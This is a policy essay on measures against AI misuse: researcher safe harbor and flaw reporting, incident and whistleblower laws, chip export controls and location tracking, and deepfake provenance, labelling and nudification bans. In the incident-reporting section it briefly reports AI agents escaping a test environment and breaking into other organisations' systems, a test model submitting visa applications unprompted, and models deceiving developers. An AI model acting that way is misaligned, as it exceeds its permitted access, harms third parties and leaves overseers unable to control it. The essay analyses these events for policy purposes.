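An independent researcher who tests a model's safeguards may be breaking the terms of service and can lose the account. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues called on companies to offer a "safe harbor", a promise not to sue or suspend people who test models in good faith and follow disclosure rules. More than 350 researchers, journalists and others signed an open letter backing the proposal. Companies can fairly object that a misuser who is caught could claim to be doing research. Longpre and colleagues suggested that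 an independent body could vet researchers beforehand or review disputed suspensions afterwards.

In 2025, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Longpre and a larger group, proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, programmes that accept every kind of flaw instead of a short list, and a central body that passes each report to all the developers it may concern. Software already has much of this, including a public catalogue that gives each known vulnerability a number. A central body would be especially useful for AI because similar training often gives different companies' models the same weakness. At present, someone who finds such a weakness has to contact each company separately and may not know which models it affects.

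The June dispute over Fable 5's safeguards might have gone better with such a system, because Anthropic and the government had no agreed scale of severity and no neutral body to judge how serious the weakness was. Coordination would not solve everything. A developer can train a model to resist a known trick but can seldom guarantee that it will resist variations, and nobody can repair the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Sending a report to more companies also makes it more likely to leak before they have all responded.

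### Reporting incidents

Incident reports differ from flaw reports in covering events that have already happened. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, broadly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers theft of a model or loss of control over it, if someone dies or is hurt as a result, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

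These thresholds are high. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic later disclosed that its models had also got into other organisations' systems. A developer might not have to report a break-in that physically hurt nobody, unless the agent had deceived the developer in the way the law describes. It would probably not have to report a criminal's use of its model for a large but ordinary fraud either.

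*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment published in November, gives a more hopeful account of the law. It says the law is meant to produce evidence for later policy by having companies design and disclose their own safety practices and having government bodies check those disclosures. New York and Illinois have since created similar frameworks. But the report also urges California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

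| Place | Whom the company tells | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | The Commission's AI Office | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm |
| California | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York, from 2027 | A state office | 72 hours |
| United States, federal | A White House task force plans a reporting system | None in law |
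| United Kingdom | No general duty for AI developers | None |

The federal system is at an early stage. In October President Trump's new AI task force told companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification", and assigned a defence official to build a channel for early warnings of breaches and failed safeguards. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, adds that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting. Its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The British government was planning changes to the law and new ways of responding to incidents, according to Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

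The incidents that pushed politicians towards these rules were mostly failures of control, with no human attacker. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, reported that the 26 members of the House of Representatives who formed an AI safety caucus in November cited the escaped agents. Rules written for such cases can still help against misuse, because they create offices and channels that could handle both kinds of incident, but they may leave out the smaller crimes that make up most known misuse.

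### Protection for whistleblowers

Existing laws often protect employees who report a crime, but they help less when the danger is legal, as much of the risk from AI was before 2025. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that departing OpenAI staff could lose shares they had already earned unless they signed agreements never to criticise the company. OpenAI apologised and released them from the agreements. The next month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for a right to warn the public about AI risks.

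California responded in SB 53. A developer may not punish an employee who reports a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The employee can report it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. The largest developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the employee monthly updates on what they have done about the report. But this protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who notices the same danger has to rely on older laws. SB 53 also doesn't give employees the right to refuse work on ethical grounds, which AI Now had recommended.

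The European Union has instead extended its general whistleblower directive to breaches of the AI Act, with effect from August 2026. The directive covers many more kinds of worker, including contractors, but only for reports about breaches of the law. The Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 to protect AI whistleblowers nationally, but Congress has not passed it. The Commons committee lists weak whistleblower protection among Britain's ten gaps.

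### Why red teaming spread furthest

Red teaming has been adopted: every leading Western developer does it, and European law requires it for the most capable models. Closer work between governments and researchers has also been adopted. That request was worded loosely enough that less would have met it, but the testing institutes are a substantial form of collaboration. Confidential disclosure and bounties have been partly adopted, because they work well for ordinary security holes but inconsistently for failures of a model's safeguards. Whistleblower protection has also been partly adopted, in California and the European Union.

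The 2018 report may have helped spread red teaming, because Amodei, Clark and Brundage all held senior posts at companies that made it routine. But Microsoft started its red team in the same year, and security specialists would surely have brought the practice to AI anyway. The evidence that the report influenced the testing institutes is weaker. In 2021 Clark and Jess Whittlestone urged governments to measure AI systems' abilities regularly, which is a large part of what AISI does, but Britain acted only after ChatGPT had made AI a political subject.

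How much control a company keeps explains much of the difference in how the measures fared. A company that red-teams its own model chooses the testers and the timing, decides what to publish and gets a better product. Voluntary government testing takes away a little more control, though the company can still refuse. Open disclosure lets outsiders decide what to examine, and whistleblower protection lets employees bypass their managers. Few companies would volunteer for that, and the main laws on it came after a scandal.

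Disclosure also has a technical problem that red teaming avoids. There is no agreed definition of a flaw in a model's behaviour, and such a flaw often can't be fully repaired. This helps to explain why companies readily pay for reports of ordinary security holes but hesitate to pay for reports of flaws in safeguards. It does not explain why researchers still risk losing their accounts by looking for flaws, since a company could change its terms of service in a day.

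## Tracking and controlling AI chips

Testing and disclosure rules apply to developers who already have a model, but governments can also step in earlier by monitoring the inputs needed to build one. In 2018 Brundage and colleagues compared this to arms control, where inspectors keep track of fissile material and chemical plants. Of the inputs they considered, hardware seemed the most obvious one to monitor. Nobody was publicly surveying the world's computing resources, and a register might show who had the capacity for AI-driven attack or defence. Governments would also need a register to limit how people used the hardware. Brundage and colleagues were unsure what it should include, since video-game consoles, for example, held a large share of the world's computing power but played little part in AI.

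They also asked whether manufacturers could build security into AI chips. A chip might prevent anyone from copying a trained model off it without first deleting the original, which would keep the number of copies fixed. It might also restrict access or keep records for an audit. Tamper-proof chips could stop a thief from duplicating an AI system with stolen hardware. But secure processors cost much more than ordinary ones, and a manufacturer could plant a weakness in its own product.

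These were open questions. Brundage and colleagues based the report's warning about export controls on a comparison with cryptography. AI and cryptography both consist of algorithms that run on general-purpose hardware, have many legitimate uses and can protect people as well as harm them, so they expected governments to try the same controls on AI. In the 1990s, supporters of the encryption program PGP got around American export controls by printing its source code as a book, which they could legally send abroad. Volunteers in Europe then scanned it back into a computer.

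### Why chips are easier to control than code

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues, sets out the case for regulating hardware. A large AI data centre uses so much electricity and cooling that outsiders can often find it. Two companies cannot use the same chip at once, whereas any number of people can use copies of a file. Officials can count chips and look up their speed. Very few firms make them. Nvidia designs most of the AI chips sold outside China, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the machines that print the finest patterns on them.

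High prices also make AI chips easier to track and control. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, cost roughly $30,000, and companies train the largest models on tens of thousands of chips.

Tracking and controlling AI chips could help control who can train a powerful model or run one on a huge scale, but it would do little to stop an individual criminal. A fraudster who wants a small open-weight model to write phishing messages needs only a good gaming computer.

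### Export controls since 2022

The United States had restricted exports of fast computers for decades before AI misuse became a policy concern, largely to hinder other countries' weapons programmes. In 2015 it refused to let Intel supply processors to upgrade a Chinese supercomputer.

The controls on AI chips began on 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department required a licence to send China any chip that exceeded limits on both processing speed and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. The department also restricted the machines for making advanced chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which exchanged data slowly enough to stay within the rules. A year later the department removed the limit on data exchange, which brought both chips under the controls. Nvidia then designed a slower chip for China, the H20.

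In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a much broader rule, which limited how many chips most countries could buy. It also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models, the kind of software control Brundage and colleagues had warned about. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, two days before companies had to comply. It had blocked sales of the H20 to China in April, but allowed them again in the summer in return for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to sales of the much faster H200 for a 25% share. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, called these sales a notable exception to the general trend in American policy toward separating the two countries' technology industries.

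The latest rule tightens the controls again. Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centres abroad, which gave them the use of chips they could not import. Since 19 November 2026, a data centre has needed a licence for its advanced chips if it provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that exporters now need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. Companies headquartered in the US are largely exempt from this requirement.

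### Thresholds based on training computation

Legislators have also used the amount of computation in a model's training run to decide which models to regulate. They measure it in operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. A developer can estimate this number before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities.

| Rule | Operations | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023 (revoked in 2025) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The developer had to report to the government |
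| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk" |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | The developer has safety and reporting duties |
| US rules on investment abroad | 10²³ and 10²⁵ | Americans must report some investments in Chinese AI developers and may not make others |

In real training an H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so 10,000 of them would reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. At a rent of $2 an hour for each chip, that would cost about $14 million. Reaching California's threshold of 10²⁶ would take the same chips about 290 days and cost about $140 million. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which is twice the European threshold and a fifth of California's.

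The executive order's lower figure for biology is the clearest sign of concern about misuse in any of these rules. The order's drafters feared that a fairly small model trained on genetic data might help someone make a biological weapon. The investment rules are about China. According to Kraus, Congress gave them a firmer legal basis in December 2025 and authorised $150 million a year for two years to run them.

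Brundage and colleagues did not propose thresholds of this kind, but one of them, Dario Amodei, helped make training computation a standard measure. In May 2018 he and Danny Hernandez, both of OpenAI, published *AI and Compute*, in which they calculated that the computation used in the largest training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months since 2012.

### Checking where a chip is

An export licence controls where a chip goes first, but it doesn't show officials where the chip is a year later. The most discussed remedy is to time how long the chip takes to answer a message from a server at a known location. The chip replies with a digital signature that only it can produce. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A chip in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore,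 would take at least 26 milliseconds to answer a Singapore server. Delaying the reply only makes the chip seem farther away, so a smuggler would have to fake the signature to make it seem closer.

In September 2026 CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* judged location checks, backed by physical inspections, the best method available. It called the cost feasible "but non-trivial" and expected the checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. It also warned that the method had significant shortcomings that had received too little attention. The checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET estimate in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is not precise enough to identify a building, but it is usually enough to distinguish Malaysia from China. Smuggled chips that never go online are harder to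 deal with because they do not respond to the checks, and an inspector has to find out whether an unresponsive chip was stolen or just switched off.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote in March 2026 that compulsory chip tracking was "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports it, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately, though never in writing, that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

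On 30 November Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI computing, known as "neoclouds", would have to use its free tracking software, Fleet Intelligence (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It gave no start date. Nvidia would also be checking its own customers, whereas CSET recommends that a certified third party run the system to avoid a conflict of interest.

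### Chip bills in Congress and China's draft controls

By early December 2026 Congress was close to passing three measures on chips as part of the annual defence bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. The negotiators had wanted the approval of Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, and Scott endorsed the measures on 3 December, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) noted. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, summarises them:

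- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also restrict remote access, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chip-making machines, including those from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron.

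The Chip Security Act is the closest of the three to what Brundage and colleagues had in mind, but it leaves a lot for the department to decide. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who claims no legal expertise, reviews the version that a House committee passed in March. That version would give the department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism", which could be software, hardware or periodic on-site audits. Rehman objects that audits need to be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are, because otherwise an owner can move the evidence. The objection is fair, and the department could address it when it writes the detailed rules.

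None of this had become law by 5 December. Congress dropped a similar measure from the previous year's defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support.

China has started to control exports as well. On 16 October 2026 it proposed restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but not to serve foreign users through a website or programming interface. Technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases is exempt. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register in advance, as ChinaTalk reported in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

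The Chinese draft mostly concerns software and know-how, so it resembles the old controls on cryptography more than the American chip rules do. It exempts what people can already download, apparently because that would be hard to control. The commerce ministry also gave preventing misuse as one of its aims, which American officials have seldom done for chips.

### Smuggling, efficiency and the cost to allies

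Smuggling is the most obvious weakness of chip controls. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, a wide range that mostly reflects how little is known. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December 2026 that he believed smuggling was happening but said his company had obeyed the rules (Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Senators also questioned him about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

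Supporters reply that export controls can work even if some chips are smuggled. Smugglers charge more, cannot offer proper support and may struggle to deliver tens of thousands of matching chips to one site. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. His statement is better evidence than most because he had no obvious reason to make American policy look effective.

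The efficiency objection is more serious in the long run, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years, less than half the European threshold. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, the basis of R1, on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to satisfy the 2022 rules. The company's published figures imply that the training took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

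Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive, answered in January 2025 that DeepSeek's costs were roughly in line with the usual trend, and that companies spend such savings on training better models, so whoever has more chips stays ahead. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, but the argument is sound for the best models. Staying ahead does not help much against misuse, which often requires only a model good enough for the crime. As costs fall, a fixed threshold will gradually stop covering models with the capabilities that prompted it, unless legislators keep lowering it, which brings in more small developers and university groups.

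Some of the burden falls on allies. ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China, and the MATCH Act would give partner countries 150 days to bring their own controls into line. Negotiators have already softened the bill, so ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of being banned from servicing them. Under the November rule, a Malaysian company needs a licence for chips that an American company next door can mostly import without one. American officials can rightly answer that controls on one country's exports fail if buyers can go to its neighbours, but that gives the Malaysian company no reason to welcome the rule. Beijing has also called the bills a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

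The controls could help limit misuse by delaying powerful open-weight models from China. Any delay so far is hard to see, since Moonshot took less than six months to roughly match Mythos 5 at hacking. The gap might have been smaller without the controls, but nobody can measure that.

### Did anyone adopt the 2018 proposal?

American officials now use hardware to limit what others can do with AI, which is the general idea that Brundage and colleagues raised, but their purpose has mostly been different. When the Commerce Department announced the 2022 controls, it cited China's military modernisation, including weapons of mass destruction, and human-rights abuses. It hardly mentioned criminals or terrorists. The concern about human-rights abuses overlaps with the 2018 report, which warned about surveillance by authoritarian states. Similarly, BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs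 export controls, explained the November rule as a way to protect national security and stop Chinese companies from getting around existing limits.

In January 2024 the department proposed a rule aimed more directly at misuse. It would require American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report any who trained a large model that could help with malicious hacking. The department had not finalised the rule when the Biden administration left office a year later. The executive order's requirement to report large computing clusters ended with the order.

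There is some evidence that people who wrote the report influenced the chip controls, but no evidence that the report itself did. Carrick Flynn, one of the 26, moved to CSET and in February 2020 published *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*. He advised against controlling general-purpose AI software and recommended controlling the equipment for making advanced chips, which is close to what the government did in 2022. Jason Matheny, who had commissioned Allen and Chan's study, founded CSET, and Helen Toner, another of the 26, was on its early staff. Matheny and a CSET colleague, Tarun Chhabra, took White House posts on technology and national security in 2021. Brundage, Belfield and Shahar Avin all co-wrote the 2024 paper on computing power, but it came too late to affect the original controls.

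A small group of researchers could plausibly have influenced a major policy this way. But the first Trump administration had already cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips and pressed the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling China its best chipmaking machines. Officials who wanted to slow China down would probably have targeted AI chips anyway.

The recommendation to monitor hardware has been partly adopted. The US government licenses many exports of advanced chips, and Epoch AI publishes estimates of where the largest data centres are, but no official body keeps an international register. The Chip Security Act, which would make location checks compulsory, was still a bill in early December. If it passes and the Commerce Department carries it out, the recommendation will be much closer to full adoption.

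Secure hardware has also been partly adopted. Nvidia's main AI chips, starting with the H100, can keep a model encrypted while it runs, so the owner of the data centre cannot read it. Customers wanted this feature to protect their secrets. No major manufacturer is known to sell a chip that deletes the original model when somebody copies it.

Chessen asked the State Department to look into export controls on AI tools. This recommendation counts as adopted because the Commerce Department did the work. In November 2018 it asked the public which AI technologies it should control, and in January 2020 it restricted one narrow kind, software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite and aerial images.

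## Forged media and undisclosed bots

The first deepfakes, in 2017, needed only a good home computer, so chip controls would not have stopped the people who made them. Most proposals for dealing with forged media concern what happens after somebody has made a fake, and they fall into four kinds that people often confuse. If a forged video shows a mayor taking a bribe, for example, detection means examining the video for traces of forgery, and it is the only one of the four that can expose a fake whose maker refuses to cooperate. Provenance is a verifiable record of a file's origin and edits, which a newspaper could use to prove that its own footage of the mayor was what its camera recorded. A labelling law requires whoever makes or publishes the video to say that it is artificial. Liability allows the state to prosecute the forger, or the mayor to sue.

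### What people asked for

Allen and Chan suggested, as one technical defence, a camera that records a fingerprint of each file as it creates it. Chessen wanted forensic tools that both citizens and officials could use on suspect recordings. He argued that browsers and platforms should build these tools in by default, as email services do with spam filters. He also wanted Congress to set up a commission to consider, among other things, whether altered video and audio needed rules like those against false advertising.

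Chesney and Citron's *Deep Fakes* covered the law in the most detail. It surveyed responses ranging from criminal penalties and civil lawsuits to economic sanctions and covert action. Chesney and Citron opposed a general ban on deep fakes because it would have prohibited satire and art as well as fraud. Their main proposal was to limit Section 230, the American law that protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what users post, so that platforms would keep that protection only if they took reasonable steps against illegal uses.

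WITNESS, a group that helps people film human-rights abuses, worried that provenance systems could harm honest witnesses. If courts and newsrooms came to expect digitally signed footage, they might disbelieve someone whose old phone couldn't sign it, and a record of who filmed what could help the police find the person who filmed. In 2019 the group argued that signing should be optional and should work without revealing a name.

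The idea that bots should identify themselves predates *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, proposed it in 2015 and compared it to the Victorian law that required someone to walk ahead of a motor vehicle with a red flag. The law professor Tim Wu called for a "Blade Runner" law in the *New York Times* in July 2017, seven months before the phrase appeared in that paper. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Deep Fakes* (2019), one speaker objected that such a duty relies rather optimistically on goodwill around the world. He mentioned the alternative of putting a digital signature on all media, which might one day be a condition for "believing our own eyes".

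### Detection

Congress responded to the call for research with the Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act, which became law in December 2020. The act directed the National Science Foundation to support research on manipulated media, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology to support work on measurements and standards. It is named after the technique behind most deepfakes at the time, but it also covers other techniques. This breadth matters because most image generators soon switched to a different technique.

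The same change makes detectors less accurate. In 2020 Facebook published the results of a public contest to detect deepfakes. The best program was right about 83% of the time on videos resembling those the contestants had trained on, but the winner was right only 65% of the time on videos they had never seen. On Deepfake-Eval-2024, a later test that used fakes from social media, the performance scores of leading open-source detectors were roughly half what they had been on older tests. Detection is still useful to an investigator who can combine it with other evidence, but a platform could not safely delete videos based on a detector's result alone.

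### How signed provenance works

The fingerprint in Allen and Chan's suggestion is a hash, a number that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. Anyone could check whether a file had changed since the camera recorded it. But a forger can also record the hash of a fake, and an honest edit, such as cropping a photograph, changes its hash.

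The main industry standard solves these problems with digital signatures and a history of edits. It comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. For a photograph, it works as follows:

1. The camera calculates the hash of the image.
2. It puts the hash in a record, with details such as the time and the camera model, and signs the record with a secret key.
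3. It attaches the record to the file, along with a certificate in which a recognised authority vouches for the key.
4. If someone crops the picture in software that supports the standard, the software adds a record of the change and the new hash, signs it with its own key and links it to the first record.
5. The viewer's software recalculates the hash, checks the signatures with the matching public keys and decides whether to trust the certificates.

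An image generator can sign its output in the same way, with a record saying that AI made the picture.

A successful check shows that the holder of a particular key signed the record and that nobody has altered the file since, but not that the scene was real. A camera pointed at a good enough screen will sign a photograph of a fake. In 2025 a photographer used a Nikon camera's multiple-exposure function to make it sign an image it had not taken, and Nikon revoked the certificates it had issued for the signing feature. A missing record proves even less, because taking a screenshot removes the record and most genuine photographs never had one. The forged video of the mayor would have no record, like most other videos.

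Camera makers have been slow to adopt the standard. Leica sold the first camera with built-in C2PA signing in 2023, and Google added it to its Pixel 10 phones in 2025. The National Security Agency recommended the system in January 2025, more than seven years after Allen and Chan asked it to look into the problem. TikTok has joined the coalition's steering committee, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026). A California law comes closest to the 2017 suggestion and will require camera and phone makers to offer signing as an option on new devices from 2028.

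### Bot and labelling laws

California passed its bot law in September 2018. It forbids anyone to use a bot online to mislead Californians about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. It does not cover bots that only harass people or bots that make phone calls, although Google had caused an outcry that May by demonstrating a program that booked a haircut by phone without disclosing that it was artificial. An early version of the bill would have made platforms investigate reports of undisclosed bots, but legislators removed that requirement after civil-liberties groups objected. No prosecution under the law is publicly known. Since January 2026, a separate California law has required companion chatbots to disclose that they are artificial if a reasonable user might be misled.

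The European duty is much wider. Chatbots and other interactive systems must tell people that they are dealing with AI, whatever the purpose of the conversation, unless this is obvious. Deepfakes must also carry labels, and AI-generated content needs machine-readable marks so that software can recognise it (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). More than 180 organisations had signed the accompanying code of practice by August.

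The dates are easy to confuse because the EU amended the AI Act just before the duties began, giving generators already on the market four more months to add machine-readable marks. The delay did not cover the duties on chatbots and deepfakes, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS points out. The fines in the first two rows below are from the AI Act itself, and the rest are from Jarovsky (2026), *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

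| EU rule | Who must comply | Applies from | Maximum fine (whichever is higher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with AI | Providers of the system | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Label deepfakes | People and organisations using AI professionally | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Add machine-readable marks | Providers of generators | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for older systems | €15 million or 3% |
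| Ban on sexual images without consent and child abuse material | Providers and users | 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% |

Since January 2020, China has required visible labels on deepfake audio and video and forbidden people to use the technique to spread false news. In September 2025 it began to require hidden labels in each file's metadata as well, and to make platforms check for them. If a platform finds a hidden label, it must tell viewers that the item is AI-generated. If it finds none but the uploader declares AI use, it must say that the item may be AI-generated. If there is neither a label nor a declaration but the platform detects traces of generation, it must mark the item as suspected. This combination of provenance, labels and detection is harder to evade than a rule that depends on the uploader's honesty. It also gives the government, which censors its critics, another reason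 to have platforms inspect what people post.

### Whether labels reach the viewer

In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video with a C2PA record to eight large platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was artificial, and it put the notice in the description, where few would look. The test took place before the European duties applied, but several of the platforms belonged to the C2PA coalition or had promised to use its standard.

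Rules are easier to enforce on advertisers than on anonymous users. Some advertisements must now carry AI labels in the EU, India, China and New York (Rijo, 2026, *AI disclosure label*), but few seem to carry them. Resemble AI, which sells detection software, examined Facebook and Instagram advertisements from 509 brands and judged that one file in eleven contained AI-made media. It found a disclosure on two of the 3,379 files it flagged (Rijo, 2026, *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*).

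Resemble has an obvious interest in such a result, and its detector must make mistakes. The figures imply about 37,000 files, so if the detector wrongly flagged 2% of the ordinary ones, nearly 700 of the 3,379 flagged files would be errors. Others may not have needed a label under any law. But the company classed 70% of the AI media as made to look real, and two disclosures would not amount to widespread compliance at any plausible error rate.

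People who do see a label may not draw the right conclusion from it. Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues found in experiments with several thousand Americans that an "AI-generated" label made people less inclined to believe a post, including when its claim was true. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to an offence. Many viewers relied on the video when judging the person's guilt, even after a specific warning that it was fake. Both teams made sure participants could see the warning, so labels probably have less effect in an ordinary social media feed.

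### Sexual imagery

The Dutch company Deeptrace made the best-known early count of what people used deepfakes for. In 2019 it found 14,678 deepfake videos online, of which 96% were pornography made without the consent of the person shown. On the pornographic sites it studied, everyone shown in the deepfakes was a woman. Deeptrace, which sold detection tools, could count only the fakes it recognised, so it would have missed a political forgery good enough to fool everyone. But there would have to be a very large number of such forgeries for pornography not to be the main use.

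Virginia extended its law on intimate images to deepfakes in 2019, and most other states followed. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act passed the House by 409 votes to 2 and became law in May 2025, after teenage victims had campaigned for it. One of them, Elliston Berry, was 14 when a classmate used AI to turn ordinary photographs of her into nudes, and her mother spent months trying to get Snapchat to remove them.

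The act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, an intimate image of someone without their consent, whether the image is real or forged. The penalty for publishing is up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. Digital-rights groups object that the act has no penalty for false requests, so a platform rushing to meet the deadline may delete lawful material. That worry is reasonable, but a longer deadline would leave victims exposed while an image spreads.

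The American law applies to the publisher and the platform, but not to the company that sells the software. The EU now bans the software too. Its lawmakers had previously dealt with deepfakes only indirectly, through rules on privacy and transparency (Euronews, 2026). In late December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added picture editing to its chatbot Grok, and users of the social network X produced an "avalanche" of sexualised deepfakes of women and girls (Seck and Maier, 2026, *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*). The EU was already amending the AI Act to simplify it, and legislators added the ban to those amendments.

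The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets a ban covering systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without explicit consent. A provider breaks the ban if it sells a system intended for this purpose, such as a "nudification" app that undresses people in photographs. It also breaks the ban if it sells a general image generator that foreseeably and repeatedly produces such material, unless it has taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this. The second rule would apply to a company that behaved as xAI did. Cartoons are exempt, and so is merely sharpening an existing intimate picture.

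When the EU's ban on AI nudification began to apply on 2 December, German researchers found that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available there, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Those sites had more than 38 million visits in October. Their operators had not left voluntarily, but it is too early to judge enforcement from a count on the first day. Only about a sixth of the visits came from the EU, so even perfect enforcement there would leave the sites most of their traffic.

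Regulators may do better by pressuring the companies these sites depend on. Indicator found that users could log in to six of ten leading nudifiers with a Google account, and five used services from the internet company Cloudflare. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* says officials had already asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services.

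Downloadable models are a harder problem. The research group AI Forensics audited small applications on Hugging Face and found that only 3% moderated their own output. The Next Web argues that the new bans target consumer apps but leave the underlying models available. That slightly understates the EU's ban, which can also cover a general-purpose system without safeguards and explicitly addresses open-source releases. But the AI Act largely leaves it to national criminal law to deal with private individuals who run a downloaded model at home.

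### Victims and public trust

These laws seem to support the common claim that legislators acted for identifiable victims and ignored the threat to public trust that the early reports stressed. The Council on Foreign Relations published a warning that deepfakes could be potent tools of covert action, and the Congressional Research Service's *Deep Fakes and National Security* (2021) presented them to Congress as a security problem. Chesney and Citron gave more space than most to people whom forgers exploit or sabotage, but *Deep Fakes* is best known for the "liar's dividend", the benefit a guilty person gets from being able to dismiss a genuine recording as fake.

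Several early US laws on bots and deepfakes covered elections. California's 2018 bot law applies to attempts to influence votes. In 2019 Texas made it a crime to publish a deepfake intended to sway an election. On 3 October that year California's governor signed two deepfake laws. One let people sue over forged pornography of them, and the other banned maliciously distributing a deceptive recording of a candidate within 60 days of an election unless it was labelled. By late 2025 more than half the states had laws on election deepfakes. In Europe, supporters of the duty to label authentic-looking AI content defended it as "democracy protection" as well as consumer protection, according to *EU will mandate labels on authentic-looking AI content starting August 2* (Bonk, 2026).

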